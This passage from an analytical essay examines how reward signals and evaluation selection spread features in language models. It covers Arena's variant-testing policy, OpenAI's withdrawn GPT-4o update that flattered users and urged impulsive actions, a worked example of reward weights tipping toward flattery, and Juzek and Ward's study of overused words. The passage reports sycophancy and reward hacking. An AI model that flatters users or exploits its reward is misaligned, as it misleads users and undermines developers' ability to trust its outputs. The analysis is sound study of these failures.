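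Choosing the most popular version of a model can make a feature more common without further training. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, allows developers to test several unreleased variants anonymously. If ten variants are equally good in substance and differences in style give their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points above average. Under the policy, that score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes correct for luck in the earlier score, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from a style voters prefer.

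### The overly agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the behavior to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

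OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

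Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average in which a unit of flattery loses 0.3 points under the main reward and gains 0.5 under user feedback. Training then discourages flattery as long as user feedback has less than 37.5% of the weight. If its weight is 25% and two changes each add 7 percentage points, either change alone raises it to 32%, and training still discourages flattery. Both together raise it to 39%, and training starts to reward flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

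OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. A small group of users who tried the model liked it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

This is better evidence of reward hacking than the Llama 4 case, because OpenAI identifies a specific reward and says the result was unintended. It supports two parts of the cost hypothesis. The scorer apparently rewarded agreement, and agreement was only weakly linked to the quality OpenAI wanted. OpenAI doesn't say how often the model flattered users before the update or which other features changed, so we can't tell whether flattery spread because it was easier to produce than the alternatives.

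### "Delve" and other overused words

Chatbots are also known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) used Meta's Llama to investigate whether learning from human feedback is responsible. They developed a way to detect word preferences that this training may have introduced. They then imitated the feedback process by asking people to choose between variants of a text, and found that people systematically preferred those containing certain words.

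The choice between variants is much like a counterfactual pair, so it is better evidence of what raters reward than a count of "delve" in published text. It doesn't show what happened in any company's training, since companies' preference data are private. Juzek and Ward point out that raters may expect different words from users, so a word that raters like can irritate users.

Overused words are a natural example of a feature that is easy to change, because swapping one verb for another takes about one token and displaces almost nothing. But thousands of words that never became notorious are just as easy to swap in, so differences in starting frequency and in raters' preferences have to explain which ones spread. The planted-word experiments could measure both, but outsiders can't do so for a commercial training run.

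### Which cases come to light

All these cases became known because someone noticed them. Testers saw that the two versions of Llama 4 behaved differently, and readers kept seeing the word "delve". People most easily notice changes that are sudden, annoying and visible in a single answer. A gradual increase in length over several releases might go unnoticed.

This selection would make the cost hypothesis look true even if it were false. Suppose training exploits 50 features that are easy to produce and 50 that are hard, and that people notice 40% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. The public record would then contain 20 easy features and 5 hard ones, so 80% of known cases would be easy even though training exploited both kinds equally. Such a gap in noticing is plausible because readers can spot an odd word or an emoji at a glance, whereas the persuasive wrong arguments that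 Wen and colleagues studied succeed because readers don't recognize them.

A feature's presence in a released model doesn't prove that training exploited it. Developers may have asked for it, or users may benefit from it, as readers of long instructions probably do from a numbered list. A feature can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. OpenAI reduced much of the sycophancy in ChatGPT within days by editing its system prompt, without retraining the model. A comparison of ChatGPT's answers before and after that edit would have shown a large drop in flattery that wasn't caused by a scorer.
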